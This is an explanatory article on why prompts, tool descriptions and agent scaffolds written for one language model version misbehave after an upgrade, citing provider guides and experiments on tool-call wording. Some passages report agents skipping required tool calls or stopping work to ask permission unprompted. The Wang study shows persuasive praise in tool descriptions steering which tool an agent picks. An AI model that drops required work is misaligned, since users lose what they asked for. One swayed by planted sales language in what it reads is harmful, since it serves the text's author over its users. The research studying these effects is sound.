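# Prompts and agent scaffolds that misbehave after a model upgrade

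## How prompts and scaffolds become fitted to one model version

Applications built on large language models send the model written instructions along with every user's message. Developers write these instructions by trial and error, testing them on whichever model they have at the time. When the provider releases a successor, developers can change the model's name in the code and keep the same instructions. Much of the old instructions still work well enough, but some make the new model behave worse than the old one did, even where the new model is better by most measures.

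In a hypothetical case, a shop runs a support agent that can search a knowledge base of returns and shipping policies. The old model often skipped the search and answered from general knowledge, telling customers about a 30-day return window that the shop has never offered. The developer added "CRITICAL: You MUST search the knowledge base." to the prompt, and the wrong answers stopped. Later the developer moves the agent to a newer model with the same prompt, and it now searches the knowledge base even when a customer types "hi" or "thanks". The line never made an exception for greetings, but the old model followed it loosely enough not to search for them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, gives a similar line, "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", as its example of text that developers wrote to get earlier models to use tools and that can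 make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse them.

### What the model reads on one request

The shop's line sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The model also receives a tool description for the search function, which explains what the tool does and when to use it. Many agents also load files of guidance, called instruction files, into the model's context. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md hold a project's conventions for coding agents, and a skill file holds directions for one kind of job. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, instruction files, the control loop that runs tool calls and returns their results, and any checking steps. It is also called a harness, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that practitioners use both terms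 loosely.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how the pieces come together. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* the cycle starts with the user's input, which the program builds into a prompt. The program queries the model, runs whatever tools the model calls, passes back the results and repeats until the model produces an answer. InfoQ (2026) breaks the first prompt of a turn into instructions (general rules such as coding standards), tools and an input list. According to ZenML, a machine-learning tooling company, OpenAI's server then lays the text out for the model in this order:

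1. a system message that OpenAI's server controls;
2. the tool definitions, which the client program provides;
3. the instructions, also from the client program;
4. the input list, with the project's AGENTS.md, details of the local environment and the user's message.

The model therefore receives one long document written by several people, few of whom have read each other's parts. The user's own words can be a tiny share of it. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counted 6,471 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) of instructions for Claude's search tool alone. He also observed that models tend to bring up whatever is in their system prompt, because its length often overwhelms a short first message.

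A model's behaviour also depends on the effort setting, an API parameter separate from the prompt text. It controls how much the model reasons and works before it answers, and on recent Claude models it runs from "low" to "max".

A model swap replaces the model under an application with a later version but keeps the prompt and scaffold that were written for the old one. In code, the swap can be a one-line change from `claude-opus-5-5` to `claude-fable-5-2`.

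### How corrections pile up

Someone usually adds a line like the shop's after seeing a failure, then retries the failing case on the current model. The case passes and the line ships. After that, nothing prompts anyone to remove it. Deleting the line while it is still necessary brings the failure back, and keeping it once it is unnecessary does no harm on the one case anyone thinks to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without good tests as stuck in "reactive loops", where they catch problems only in production and fixing one failure creates others.

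In May 2025, Willison compared Anthropic's published prompts for Claude 4 to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very stupid. He wrote that a system prompt can often be read as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do" before someone told it to stop. In April, Willison (2026) quoted an example from OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. That instruction was probably written in response to behavior someone had already seen.

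Some of these corrections disappear in later versions of a prompt. The Claude 3.7 prompt instructed the model to count letters one by one and to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it. Both instructions were gone from the Claude 4 prompt. When Willison tested Claude Sonnet 4, it counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly without help. But when he gave it a modified riddle in which the surgeon is plainly the boy's father, it answered that the boy must have two fathers, and restoring the puzzle instruction did not fix the error. These are single trials, but they suggest that an instruction may be removed either because the model no longer has the fault or because the instruction no longer corrects it.

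A prompt correction applies to a particular model version, and a later model can need it again after it has been dropped. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The company removed the line for Opus 4.7, "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way" (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). By September, the same ban was in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a different line of models (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). The prompt for its predecessor, Fable 5, did not include the ban.

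Anthropic pruned the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, in the same way when the agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the prompt before and after and finds that Anthropic cut 26 lines and added 7, taking it from 188 lines to 169. Some "hot-fix" instructions seem to have moved into the model itself, but comparing two prompts shows only which lines changed, not why. The evidence is also limited because the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat products omit the tool descriptions.

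In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that when the team reviewed its old instructions, it found some that were right about 90% of the time and wrong the other 10%. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar gives an example in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Claude Code's prompt used to make "no comments" the default for new code and limit any comment to one short line. The team knew this was bad guidance for some requests, such as very complex code that needs a longer explanation, but accepted the tradeoff because older models, left alone, often wrote incorrect comments.

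Here the fitting was deliberate. A blunt rule guarded against a common fault in the old model, which justified the occasional bad results it caused. A model that writes sensible comments unaided gains nothing from the rule but still has the occasional bad results. Anthropic therefore keeps a different system prompt for each model, and Wu told Willison that the older models still get the full text.

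This is harder for an outside developer than for Anthropic's product team, which talks to the people who train the model. Some lines in the shop developer's prompt are essential and others are no longer needed, and the developer can't tell from the wording which are which.

### Errors and silent changes

Some scaffolds fail with an explicit error after a model upgrade. Developers used to prefill replies by writing the first characters of the model's answer, such as an opening brace so that the model would continue in JSON. They also set thinking budgets by hand, which capped the number of tokens the model could use to reason before answering. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefilled final reply, and those from 4.7 on reject manual budgets. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* gives the error for prefilling as "This model does not support assistant message prefill."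 In both cases, the server rejects the request with status code 400, and the application gets no answer.

The prefill error is disruptive but obvious. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted the raw error message to a support forum under the title *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, complaining that 70% or more of requests would fail. The user could not tell whether the model or Google's request had changed, but knew without running a test suite that something had.

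After a silent change, the server still returns a successful reply, and only its content, cost or speed differs. Providers' documents distinguish silent changes from breaking ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists "Breaking changes" and "Behavior changes" from Fable 5.1 under separate headings, and the checklist in OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* includes checking whether the likely fix is "prompt-only" or requires code changes.

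The simplest silent change is in the default effort level, which is set outside the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort unless the developer sets a level, and Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high. An application that never set one therefore runs a level higher after moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and the developer discovers the change from the bill. Setting the level explicitly solves only part of the problem, because Anthropic also recalibrates the levels between models. It warns that a given level on Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5.

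A model upgrade can make prompt text and settings fail together. On Fable 5.1, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually keeps the model from thinking first, so a developer might rely on it to fit replies under a small output limit. In Anthropic's testing, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Thinking counts toward the limit, so the model can reach the limit before it starts the reply. In that case, the request succeeds but the customer sees a blank reply.

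Fixing an error after an upgrade can change a scaffold's behavior without raising a new error. Earlier Sonnet models let a developer force a tool call through a parameter, but Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for it. Anthropic recommends letting the model choose and adding a sentence to the prompt about when to use the tool. The model can then answer without calling the tool, so a call that the code used to guarantee now depends on the prompt's wording and how that model version interprets it. Replacing a thinking budget with an effort level causes a milder version of this problem, because no fixed rule converts one to the other.

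Providers and developers report four recurring kinds of silent failure in carried-over prompts. Over-triggering, the support agent's problem, means that the model uses a tool, skill or behaviour where the task does not call for it. The usual first remedy is to soften the wording. In a literal reading, the model does what an instruction says without inferring the exceptions or extras its author intended, so "can you suggest some changes" sometimes brings suggestions and no edits. Outdated or conflicting rules either make the new model compensate for a fault it does not have or give it opposite instructions from two files. Shihipar's team, for example, found "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" in a single request. Duplicated scaffold steps make the model repeat work it already does unasked, such as checking its own answer.

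The four overlap. For example, an agent that runs a search when the user says "hi" is over-triggering because it takes the word "MUST" in its prompt literally. That instruction was added to fix under-triggering, where the old model failed to use a tool when the task called for it.

Some of these failures happen because the new model is better, and none of them require it to be worse. Anthropic links over-triggering in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to the models being more responsive to the system prompt than their predecessors. Similarly, it says Opus 5 verifies its own work well without being told to, so verification instructions left over from older prompts add tokens and delay. A newer model can show all four failures and still score higher overall, because most scores measure something else. Wu told Willison that before Claude Code adopts a new model, the team runs its whole set of tests to confirm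 that the model is strictly better. The team optimises first for capability, meaning whether the model makes the right decisions, fixes the bug and passes the tests. Habits that annoy users, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to go on, needed separate tests, and she said the coverage was still incomplete. An average score can also rise even though the new model fails some cases that the old one got right, which are called negative flips. The support agent that searches on every "hi" would not even count as a negative flip. It still greets the customer correctly, so it passes a test of its answers even though the shop pays for the search.

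## Emphatic instructions that make a newer model overuse tools

For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic suggests softening lines like the shop's by changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...", which removes the emphasis but keeps the condition. The shop's line is worse than Anthropic's example because it has no condition and requires a search for every message.

A prompt can also push a model toward a tool without capitals. Anthropic says that instructions like "If in doubt, use [tool]" cause over-triggering on Opus 4.6. This instruction favours a call in every borderline case, and a support agent sees many of those. "Default to using [tool]" works in much the same way. Anthropic's replacement is "Use [tool] when it would enhance your understanding of the problem", which leaves the model to judge each case. Anthropic also uses "when in doubt" wording to reduce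 unwanted behaviour. Its sample text for a model that thinks too long before easy replies ends with "When in doubt, respond directly."

Anthropic also advises developers to cut back on what it calls anti-laziness prompting, text that urges the model to be thorough or to use tools aggressively, because the 4.6 models do more of this unprompted. Opus 4.6 explores a lot before it starts work, especially at higher effort settings, and may follow several lines of research that nobody asked for. It also tends to hand work to subagents, separate model runs that each take on part of a task. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent exploring a codebase when a single text search would be faster. If softer wording doesn't help, the company suggests lowering the effort setting.

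Prompts can still use capitals. In the same guide, Anthropic offers a sample prompt to keep coding agents from describing files they have not opened, which includes the instruction "MUST read the file before answering". That instruction applies only when the user refers to a specific file, so it has fewer chances to cause unnecessary tool calls than the shop's line.

### Cursor's prompt for GPT-5

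OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, published in August 2025, describes the same problem in more detail and with a different model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that parts of Cursor's system prompt no longer suited the model. The guide's example is a block labelled `maximize_context_understanding`. It began with "Be THOROUGH when gathering information. Make sure you have the FULL picture before replying," followed by an instruction to make additional tool calls or ask clarifying questions as needed.

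Older models had needed this encouragement. GPT-5 already gathered context on its own, and on smaller tasks the block often made it search repeatedly when it could have answered from what it knew. Cursor removed "maximize" from the label and toned down the language about thoroughness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 then decided better when to search and when to rely on its own knowledge, while remaining highly autonomous.

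Cursor softened the wording, but it also narrowed the condition and gave the instruction a new label. The old text applied before every reply, while the new text tells the model to gather more information if it has made an edit that may only partly meet the request and it is not confident in the result. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement, and OpenAI gives no figures to show which. OpenAI still turned the example into a general tip for coding with GPT-5, "Avoid overly firm language".

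GPT-5 also had the opposite fault in the same product, sometimes stopping during long tasks to ask the user for clarification or next steps. Cursor dealt with this by adding text explaining that users see each edit as a proposal they can reject, and that the model should "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan. So the prompt had to encourage searching less and editing more. Softening the whole prompt might have fixed the excessive searching but made the interruptions worse.

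To reduce tool calls, OpenAI recommends a lower reasoning setting, which affects both how much GPT-5 reasons and how readily it calls tools. It also recommends telling the model when to stop searching. One sample prompt lets the model stop once it can name the exact content to change, or once about 70% of the top results point to one area. A stricter sample allows at most two tool calls and accepts an answer "even if it might not be fully correct". OpenAI calls that clause an escape hatch. Without it, the prompt would limit searching but still leave the model trying to reach full certainty.

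The guide also has sample text for the opposite purpose, making GPT-5 more persistent, which includes "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". A developer who pastes that in adds another absolute rule written for one model version, and it will still be in the prompt after the next model swap.

### Why the same line has a larger effect

A small formula can show how one line helps an old model and causes trouble in a new one. All the numbers here are invented for illustration and do not describe any real model. Suppose the chance that the model calls a tool is

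`P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^-(b + w))`

where b is the model's own tendency to call the tool in a given situation and w is the push from the instruction. When b and w add up to zero, the chance is 50%. Higher sums bring it closer to 100% and lower sums closer to 0%. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

For the shop's old model, let b be -0.5 on messages that need a search and -4 on messages that don't. With no instruction, the model searches on only 38% of the messages that need it, which is the fault the developer noticed. A plain instruction, with w = 1, raises that to 62%. An emphatic instruction, with w = 3, raises it to 92%, but the model then also searches on 27% of the messages that don't need it. The developer either doesn't notice these unneeded searches or accepts them.

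The new model has a stronger tendency to search on its own, with b at 1.5 for messages that need a search and -2.5 for those that don't. Under the emphatic line, it searches on 99% of the messages that need it and 62% of those that don't, compared with 92% and 18% under plain wording. On the messages that need a search, the model was already near the flat top of the curve, so the emphasis could raise the rate only a little. On the others it was near the steep part, and the same push raised the rate from 8% with no instruction to 62%.

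Now suppose that 300 of every 1,000 messages need a search. If the shop keeps the emphatic line when it swaps models, the agent makes about 20 more useful searches and almost 250 more needless ones. Softening the line then removes about 308 needless searches but also about 20 useful ones, a loss the providers don't mention in their advice. With these numbers, softening is worthwhile unless one missed search harms the shop more than about 16 needless ones. That could easily be true for an agent that quotes refund terms, but it is unlikely for one that recommends socks.

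### A higher tendency or a stronger response

The example assumes that the new model has a higher b, meaning it is more inclined to call tools whatever the prompt contains. A new model could instead have the same b as the old one but respond more strongly to instructions. If every push counts one and a half times as much as before, the emphatic line has an effect of 4.5 instead of 3, and the model searches on 98% of the messages that need a search and 62% of those that don't. A developer could hardly tell this model from the one with the higher b by looking at the logs.

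The table gives the invented search rates for all three models. In each cell, the first figure is for messages that need a search and the second is for messages that don't.

| Model | No line (w = 0) | Plain line (w = 1) | Emphatic line (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 38% / 2% | 62% / 5% | 92% / 27% |
| New model with a higher b | 82% / 8% | 92% / 18% | 99% / 62% |
| New model with a stronger response to w | 38% / 2% | 73% / 8% | 98% / 62% |

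When the developer deletes the line, the new model with the higher b still makes most of the searches it should, but the one with the stronger response goes back to skipping them, and even the plain line only brings it to 73%. It is therefore useful to run the agent without the line, on cases that need the tool, before deciding whether to delete the line or reword it.

Providers describe both causes without separating them. Anthropic calls Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more responsive to the system prompt, which corresponds to a stronger response to w. In a June 2026 version of its guide, Anthropic added a warning that Opus 4.5, with extended thinking off, is particularly sensitive to the word "think" and its variants, and suggested words such as "consider" instead. Anthropic also says that tools that under-triggered in previous models are likely to trigger appropriately now, which corresponds to a higher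 b. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as both proactive at gathering context and "extraordinarily receptive" to prompt instructions about tool calling.

The guides give few figures that would settle the matter. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.5 or 4.6 makes needless calls under either wording. It says a prompt can raise parallel tool calling from a "high success rate", which it doesn't quantify, to "about 100 percent", but that concerns whether the model makes several independent calls at once. OpenAI reports a rise from 73.9% to 78.2% on Tau-Bench Retail, a test of customer-service agents, but attributes it to an API change that lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning. It describes the results of Cursor's rewrite without figures.

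Neither company reports a controlled test of emphasis in its guide. Such a test would change only the capitals, or only "MUST" or "CRITICAL", and run both versions on an old model and a new one. It would need some messages that require the tool and some that don't, because a single overall call rate would mix useful searches with needless ones. The next section covers related experiments on the wording of tool descriptions. Anthropic tells developers to treat a technique that names a model as "measured on that model", so it may have unpublished results. The case for softening rests on what the two companies say they saw in their own and their customers' use. Those reports are a good reason to test the change, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect will be in any particular application.

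### Opus 4.7 and 4.8 call tools less

A developer who softened a prompt to curb Opus 4.6's tool use could soon find that a newer model uses tools too little. Anthropic says in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026) that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. It advises developers who want more searching or file reading to describe when and why the model should use the tool. In its migration guide for Opus 5, which also covers the differences between 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic also recommends raising the effort setting. It reports substantially more tool use in agentic search and coding at "high" and at "xhigh", a level between "high" and "max".

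Anthropic says that the drop in tool calls produces better results in most cases. A model saves time when it skips a search because the answer is already in the conversation. Some users reported that Opus 4.7 skipped calls the task required, according to claudekit's *Claude Opus 4.8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported the release of Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and the claudekit summary says that this model is less likely to skip required calls.

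Opus 4.8 did not return to the habits of Opus 4.6, however. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* still describes a tendency to favour reasoning over tool calls, and suggests higher effort or a clear description of why and how the model should use a tool such as web search. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes tool calling as more efficient, with fewer steps for the same intelligence. A model can make fewer calls overall and still miss fewer of the necessary ones if it has become better at recognising which calls are needed. In the formula, b would rise for needed calls and fall for the others. Changing the emphasis of an unconditional instruction cannot do this, because it moves b in the same direction for both kinds of call.

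The formula also shows how the softened prompt can fail after another upgrade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next model has b = 0 on messages that need a search and b = -4 on the rest. The plain line now produces a search on only 73% of the messages that need one. The original emphatic line would have produced a search on 95% of them, but also on 27% of the messages that don't need one. A developer who softened the prompt for the previous model therefore has more missed searches than one who kept the emphatic line.

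The June version of Anthropic's guide made this mistake easy. It presented its techniques as applying to all current Claude models, which by then included Opus 4.8. The advice to soften emphatic wording named only Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but a developer skimming for migration tips could have missed that. The later version adds that developers should re-check a technique that names one model against their own tests before applying it to another.

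Default settings can also hide the change. When Opus 4.7 arrived in Claude Code, Anthropic raised the default effort to "xhigh" and moved users who had never chosen a level to it. Since more effort brings more tool use, those users may have noticed little difference. An application that ran the model at low effort didn't get that offsetting increase, and Anthropic says that at low and medium effort Opus 4.7 limits its work to what the prompt asked for. Teams using different effort levels could therefore accurately report opposite experiences of the same model.

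Subagent use has varied even more between models. Opus 4.6 tends to overuse subagents, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 start fewer by default. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic offered sample text that tells the model to start several subagents at once when it has many files or items to work through. Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and Anthropic now recommends telling it when delegation is justified or capping the number of subagents. A line that a team added to get Opus 4.7 to delegate may well make Opus 5 delegate too much.

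### Wording for calls that matter

When Opus 4.7 or 4.8 calls a tool too rarely, Anthropic recommends explaining when and why to use it rather than bringing the capitals back. This is close to the "Use this tool when..." wording it recommends for reducing overuse. Anthropic also advises giving reasons for instructions in general, because Claude can generalise from them. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them.

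The shop could write: "Search the knowledge base before answering questions about returns, shipping or refunds, because our policies differ from other shops'. Greetings and thanks need no search." If the model follows the condition, this instruction encourages searches only where the shop wants them. The results should therefore depend less on how readily a particular model calls tools, but this is an inference that the shop would have to test on each version.

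Anthropic writes at least one high-stakes tool instruction in this style, a block of text that developers can add to applications that might receive questions about children's medicine. If web search is available, Claude should check the product's label before giving a dose; otherwise, it should refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. A mistake could injure a child, yet the block contains no "CRITICAL" or "MUST". It states which questions it applies to and what to do when Claude can't search. Anthropic publishes versions of the block for different models and tells developers to use the one for the model they call, exactly as written.

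At least one practitioner, rentierdigital, keeps the stronger language. In a guide to migrating Claude Opus prompts, rentierdigital recommends "MUST" for essential calls, such as reading live data before making a decision, and suggests leaving optional calls alone. The rewritten instruction also names the exact tool and rules out the fallback that the model would otherwise use. As with Cursor's rewrite, these changes were made together, so the "MUST" may contribute very little.

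Developers could once force an essential tool call through the API, however the prompt was worded, but Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error if they try. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to state in the prompt when the tool applies. A scaffold can still run the search in its own code and pass the results to the model with the customer's message. This guarantees the search on every model version, but unless the code can recognise a greeting, the shop again pays to search its returns policy whenever a customer types "hi".

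## What experiments show about the wording of tool descriptions

A developer defines a tool for the API as structured data, with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Before the model runs, software turns that data into text and adds it to the context. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) prints a complete prompt for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The system turn first tells the model that it may call functions. It then defines the only tool, which has the name `write_file`, the description "Write file." and two parameters. Instructions for formatting a call follow, and the user's request comes last.

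When Qwen3-8B runs with its thinking mode off, the first token of its reply shows whether it is calling a tool, because a tool call begins with a special marker and a direct answer begins with ordinary text. The tool's name follows a few tokens after the marker. The model predicts both the first token and the name from the whole context, including the tool descriptions, so editing a description can change whether it calls a tool and which one it picks.

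### Choosing between tools

The simplest experiment gives a model two identical tools and edits the description of one. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*, Faghih et al. (2025) found that adding one assertive sentence to a description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Other edits added a claim that the tool was actively maintained or examples of its use, and combining edits raised the ratio to more than ten. The published paper compares 17 models, up from ten in an earlier preprint.

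Developers correcting an old model's behavior can write a tool description that reads like an advertisement without meaning to. Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool for looking up orders, and the old model kept using it for policy questions. To correct this, the developer adds "the best source for customer questions" to the knowledge base's description. The developer has now recommended the knowledge base without explaining which questions it can answer.

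Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested the effect of praise in tool descriptions separately from that of information. In each trial, a small OpenAI model (GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini) received one request and two tools, and had to call one of them. Wang wrote four kinds of praise: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, expert endorsement and promises of delighted users. A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. Other descriptions added a verifiable specification instead, such as a forecast grid resolution of 9 km. Wang used neutral filler to even out the lengths and ran every trial with the tools in both orders.

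Wang preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the main data. All four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model chose the tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A verifiable specification had no more influence than a single superlative, "world-class". For nano, the specification added 28 points and the superlative added 31, while for mini each added about 39.

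Wang also held back three types of application until the analysis was locked. On these, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect. The tests of single kinds could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points, so they don't rule out smaller ones.

The study has some weaknesses. Wang kept the preregistered plan in the project's own repository instead of an outside registry, and amended it before the main data collection, changing both the primary models and the statistical method. Two independent raters had not finished checking the praise for hidden factual claims, so Wang calls the results provisional. For budget reasons, Wang also ran the praise study with mini on only three of the 11 main applications.

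Praise did the most harm when the praised tool had a numeric limit too low for the task, such as an email tool that could reach only 3 people when the request listed 120. In these trials, nano picked the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang grouped the trials by type of limitation after seeing the data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

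Putting the limits in structured fields and removing the praise raised nano's rate of correct choices on these tasks from 49% to 88%. With a description in ordinary prose without praise, nano chose correctly 84% of the time, so a developer could get most of the benefit by deleting the praise.

The order of the tools also matters. With identical descriptions, both OpenAI models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In Wang's earlier exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool by 59 percentage points. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sets of equivalent tools and found that each model either strongly favoured one provider or tended to choose tools listed earlier. The order of a scaffold's tool list can therefore suit one model better than another, even if nobody chose that order deliberately.

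Praise also affected some models more than others. On the three applications that both mini and nano ran, expert endorsement added 24 points for mini but only 5 for nano. In the exploratory trials, no single kind of praise had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model chose a description full of sales language over a neutral one 68% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 95% of the time.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

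Wang's trials required the model to call a tool, so they can't show whether wording makes a model call one it doesn't need. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) let the model choose whether to call a tool. They gave six open models questions such as how many heavy atoms a molecule contains, along with tools that could compute the answer. They asked each question in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. The tool description stayed the same and included an instruction to write a line beginning with "CALL" to use a tool. A program then ran the tool and added the result to the text.

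For one molecule, Qwen3-8B called the tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, the model tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong.

The next experiment tested three versions of the tool description, including the original (description A), on three of the models. The table gives the share of molecule questions on which each model called a tool, averaged over the five question wordings. The figure in brackets is the gap, in percentage points, between the wordings with the highest and lowest call rates.

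| Model | Description A | Description B | Description C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% (43) | 97% (7) | 88% (34) |
| Phi-4 | 50% (27) | 94% (6) | 64% (30) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% (22) | 100% (0) | 98% (11) |

Description B made all three models call a tool almost every time, however the question was worded. With description C, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool nearly as often, but Phi-4 skipped the tool on more than a third of the questions. A developer who tested only Llama might have thought B and C were interchangeable.

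Moving a tool description can have as large an effect as rewriting it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski moved the description into the system turn and measured how much each model's call rate changed under each of five wordings. The largest change was between 24 and 51 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. On the molecule questions, the move led Qwen3-8B to call a tool every time under all five wordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the highest and lowest call rates across the five wordings grew from 22 points to 52.

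Instructions about answer format can also suppress tool calls. When the wording ended with "Respond with only the option letter," Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3% of molecule questions, compared with at least 61% under the other four wordings. Without format instructions, it called a tool every time. A model that takes "only" literally cannot write a tool call first. Removing the instructions made much less difference to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and no single wording was the worst for every model.

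Most of these results come from the plain-text method, but commercial agents usually declare tools in the model's native tool-calling format. With native calling, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool on every molecule question. Wording still affected call rates on tasks where the tools returned only intermediate values. On questions about financial tables, Mistral's call rate ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording, a wider gap than with the plain-text method.

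Turning thinking on or off changed call rates even more than changing the descriptions did. Qwen3-8B called a tool on 84% of molecule questions with thinking off and 12% with it on. Anthropic reports the opposite for Opus 4.7, which uses tools more at higher effort. A developer comparing two model versions therefore has to match their reasoning settings before attributing a change in tool use to the description.

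The study also didn't test over-triggering, because it included no requests where a tool call was unnecessary. On the molecule questions, a model that called a tool was right at least 97% of the time under every wording, so nearly every extra call helped, and description B is excellent by this measure. The same kind of description could make the shop's agent search when a customer types "thanks".

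The researchers also tried putting the tool's result straight into the prompt, so the model didn't have to call it. All six models then answered at least 98% of the molecule questions correctly, and the wording of the question hardly mattered. This supports having the scaffold run an essential search itself, at least where the code can tell which search is needed.

### What happens inside the model

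Gong and colleagues looked for where in Qwen3-8B the choice between calling a tool and answering in text is made. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the opening verb. The model called the `write_file` tool when the verb was one like "write" and answered in text when it was one like "discuss". The researchers kept only pairs that showed this switch, so the study doesn't show how often changing the verb has that effect in general.

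A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded those numbers at layer 24, at the last position before the reply, for 300 pairs of requests. They then averaged the difference within each pair:

`v = average of (h_write - h_discuss)`

Here h is the list of numbers for one request, and the researchers call v the tool-call vector. They tested v on 200 other pairs without changing the text of the requests. Adding v while the model processed a "discuss" request made it call the tool every time, and subtracting v while it processed a "write" request stopped every call.

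The vector also worked outside these short coding prompts, though less reliably. In simulated customer-service conversations with 16 or more tools, subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The researchers also removed parts of the scaffold to find out where the tendency to call a tool came from. With the full scaffold, the average probability of a tool call was 85% for requests with neutral verbs such as "handle" and 0.4% for those with verbs such as "discuss". The model almost never called the tool without the formatting instructions, but when given only those instructions, it called the tool on nearly every request, including the "discuss" ones. Removing only the tool's definition raised the probability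 for "discuss" requests to 41%.

In this scaffold, the formatting instructions created a strong tendency to call a tool, and the tool's definition made the model more responsive to what the user wanted. Replacing the definition with unrelated text of the same length produced part of this effect, so the definition's content was not the only cause. Verbs such as "discuss" suppressed the tendency to call the tool. When the researchers switched off the five internal features that contributed most to this suppression, the model called the tool on 25.5% of "discuss" requests.

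The findings fit the earlier call-probability formula and suggest that an unwanted call can come from too little suppression as well as too much encouragement. If so, "Greetings and thanks need no search" might help the shop in a way that removing capitals doesn't. This is a guess, because Gong and colleagues varied the user's verb and never tested exceptions written into a system prompt. They also used the same description, "Write file.", in all the main coding prompts, so the study can't show which descriptions work best.

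The researchers found a similar vector in six other models, but they had to calculate it separately for each one, often at a different layer. Adding each model's vector in customer-service conversations produced calls on 83% of text turns in Qwen3-4B and 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B. The two models have the same nominal size and come from successive generations, but the difference may have nothing to do with the upgrade, because the researchers calculated one vector from coding tasks and the other from customer-service conversations.

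### From different models to a successor

The same edit to a tool description changes the call rate, p, by different amounts in different models. Some of that difference arises because the models had different call rates before the edit. Measuring the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 - p)), corrects for much of this.

In the table above, switching from description A to B raised Phi-4's call rate by 44 points and Qwen3-8B's by 13. In log-odds, the increases are much closer, at about 2.7 and 1.8. Switching from A to C raised Phi-4's rate by 14 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 9, but in log-odds Phi-4's increase was only about 0.6, while Llama's was about 1.8. These rough figures, based on averages, still suggest that the models respond differently to the same text even after allowing for their starting rates.

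A description tuned on one model is therefore not calibrated for another. It may still work well, but a good call rate on the old model doesn't show that it will. The evidence is less direct for upgrades, because Phi-4 and Llama come from different companies, while two successive Claude models may have much more in common. None of the four main studies was designed to compare a model with its direct successor under the same descriptions, and Wang's nano and mini are two sizes from one generation.

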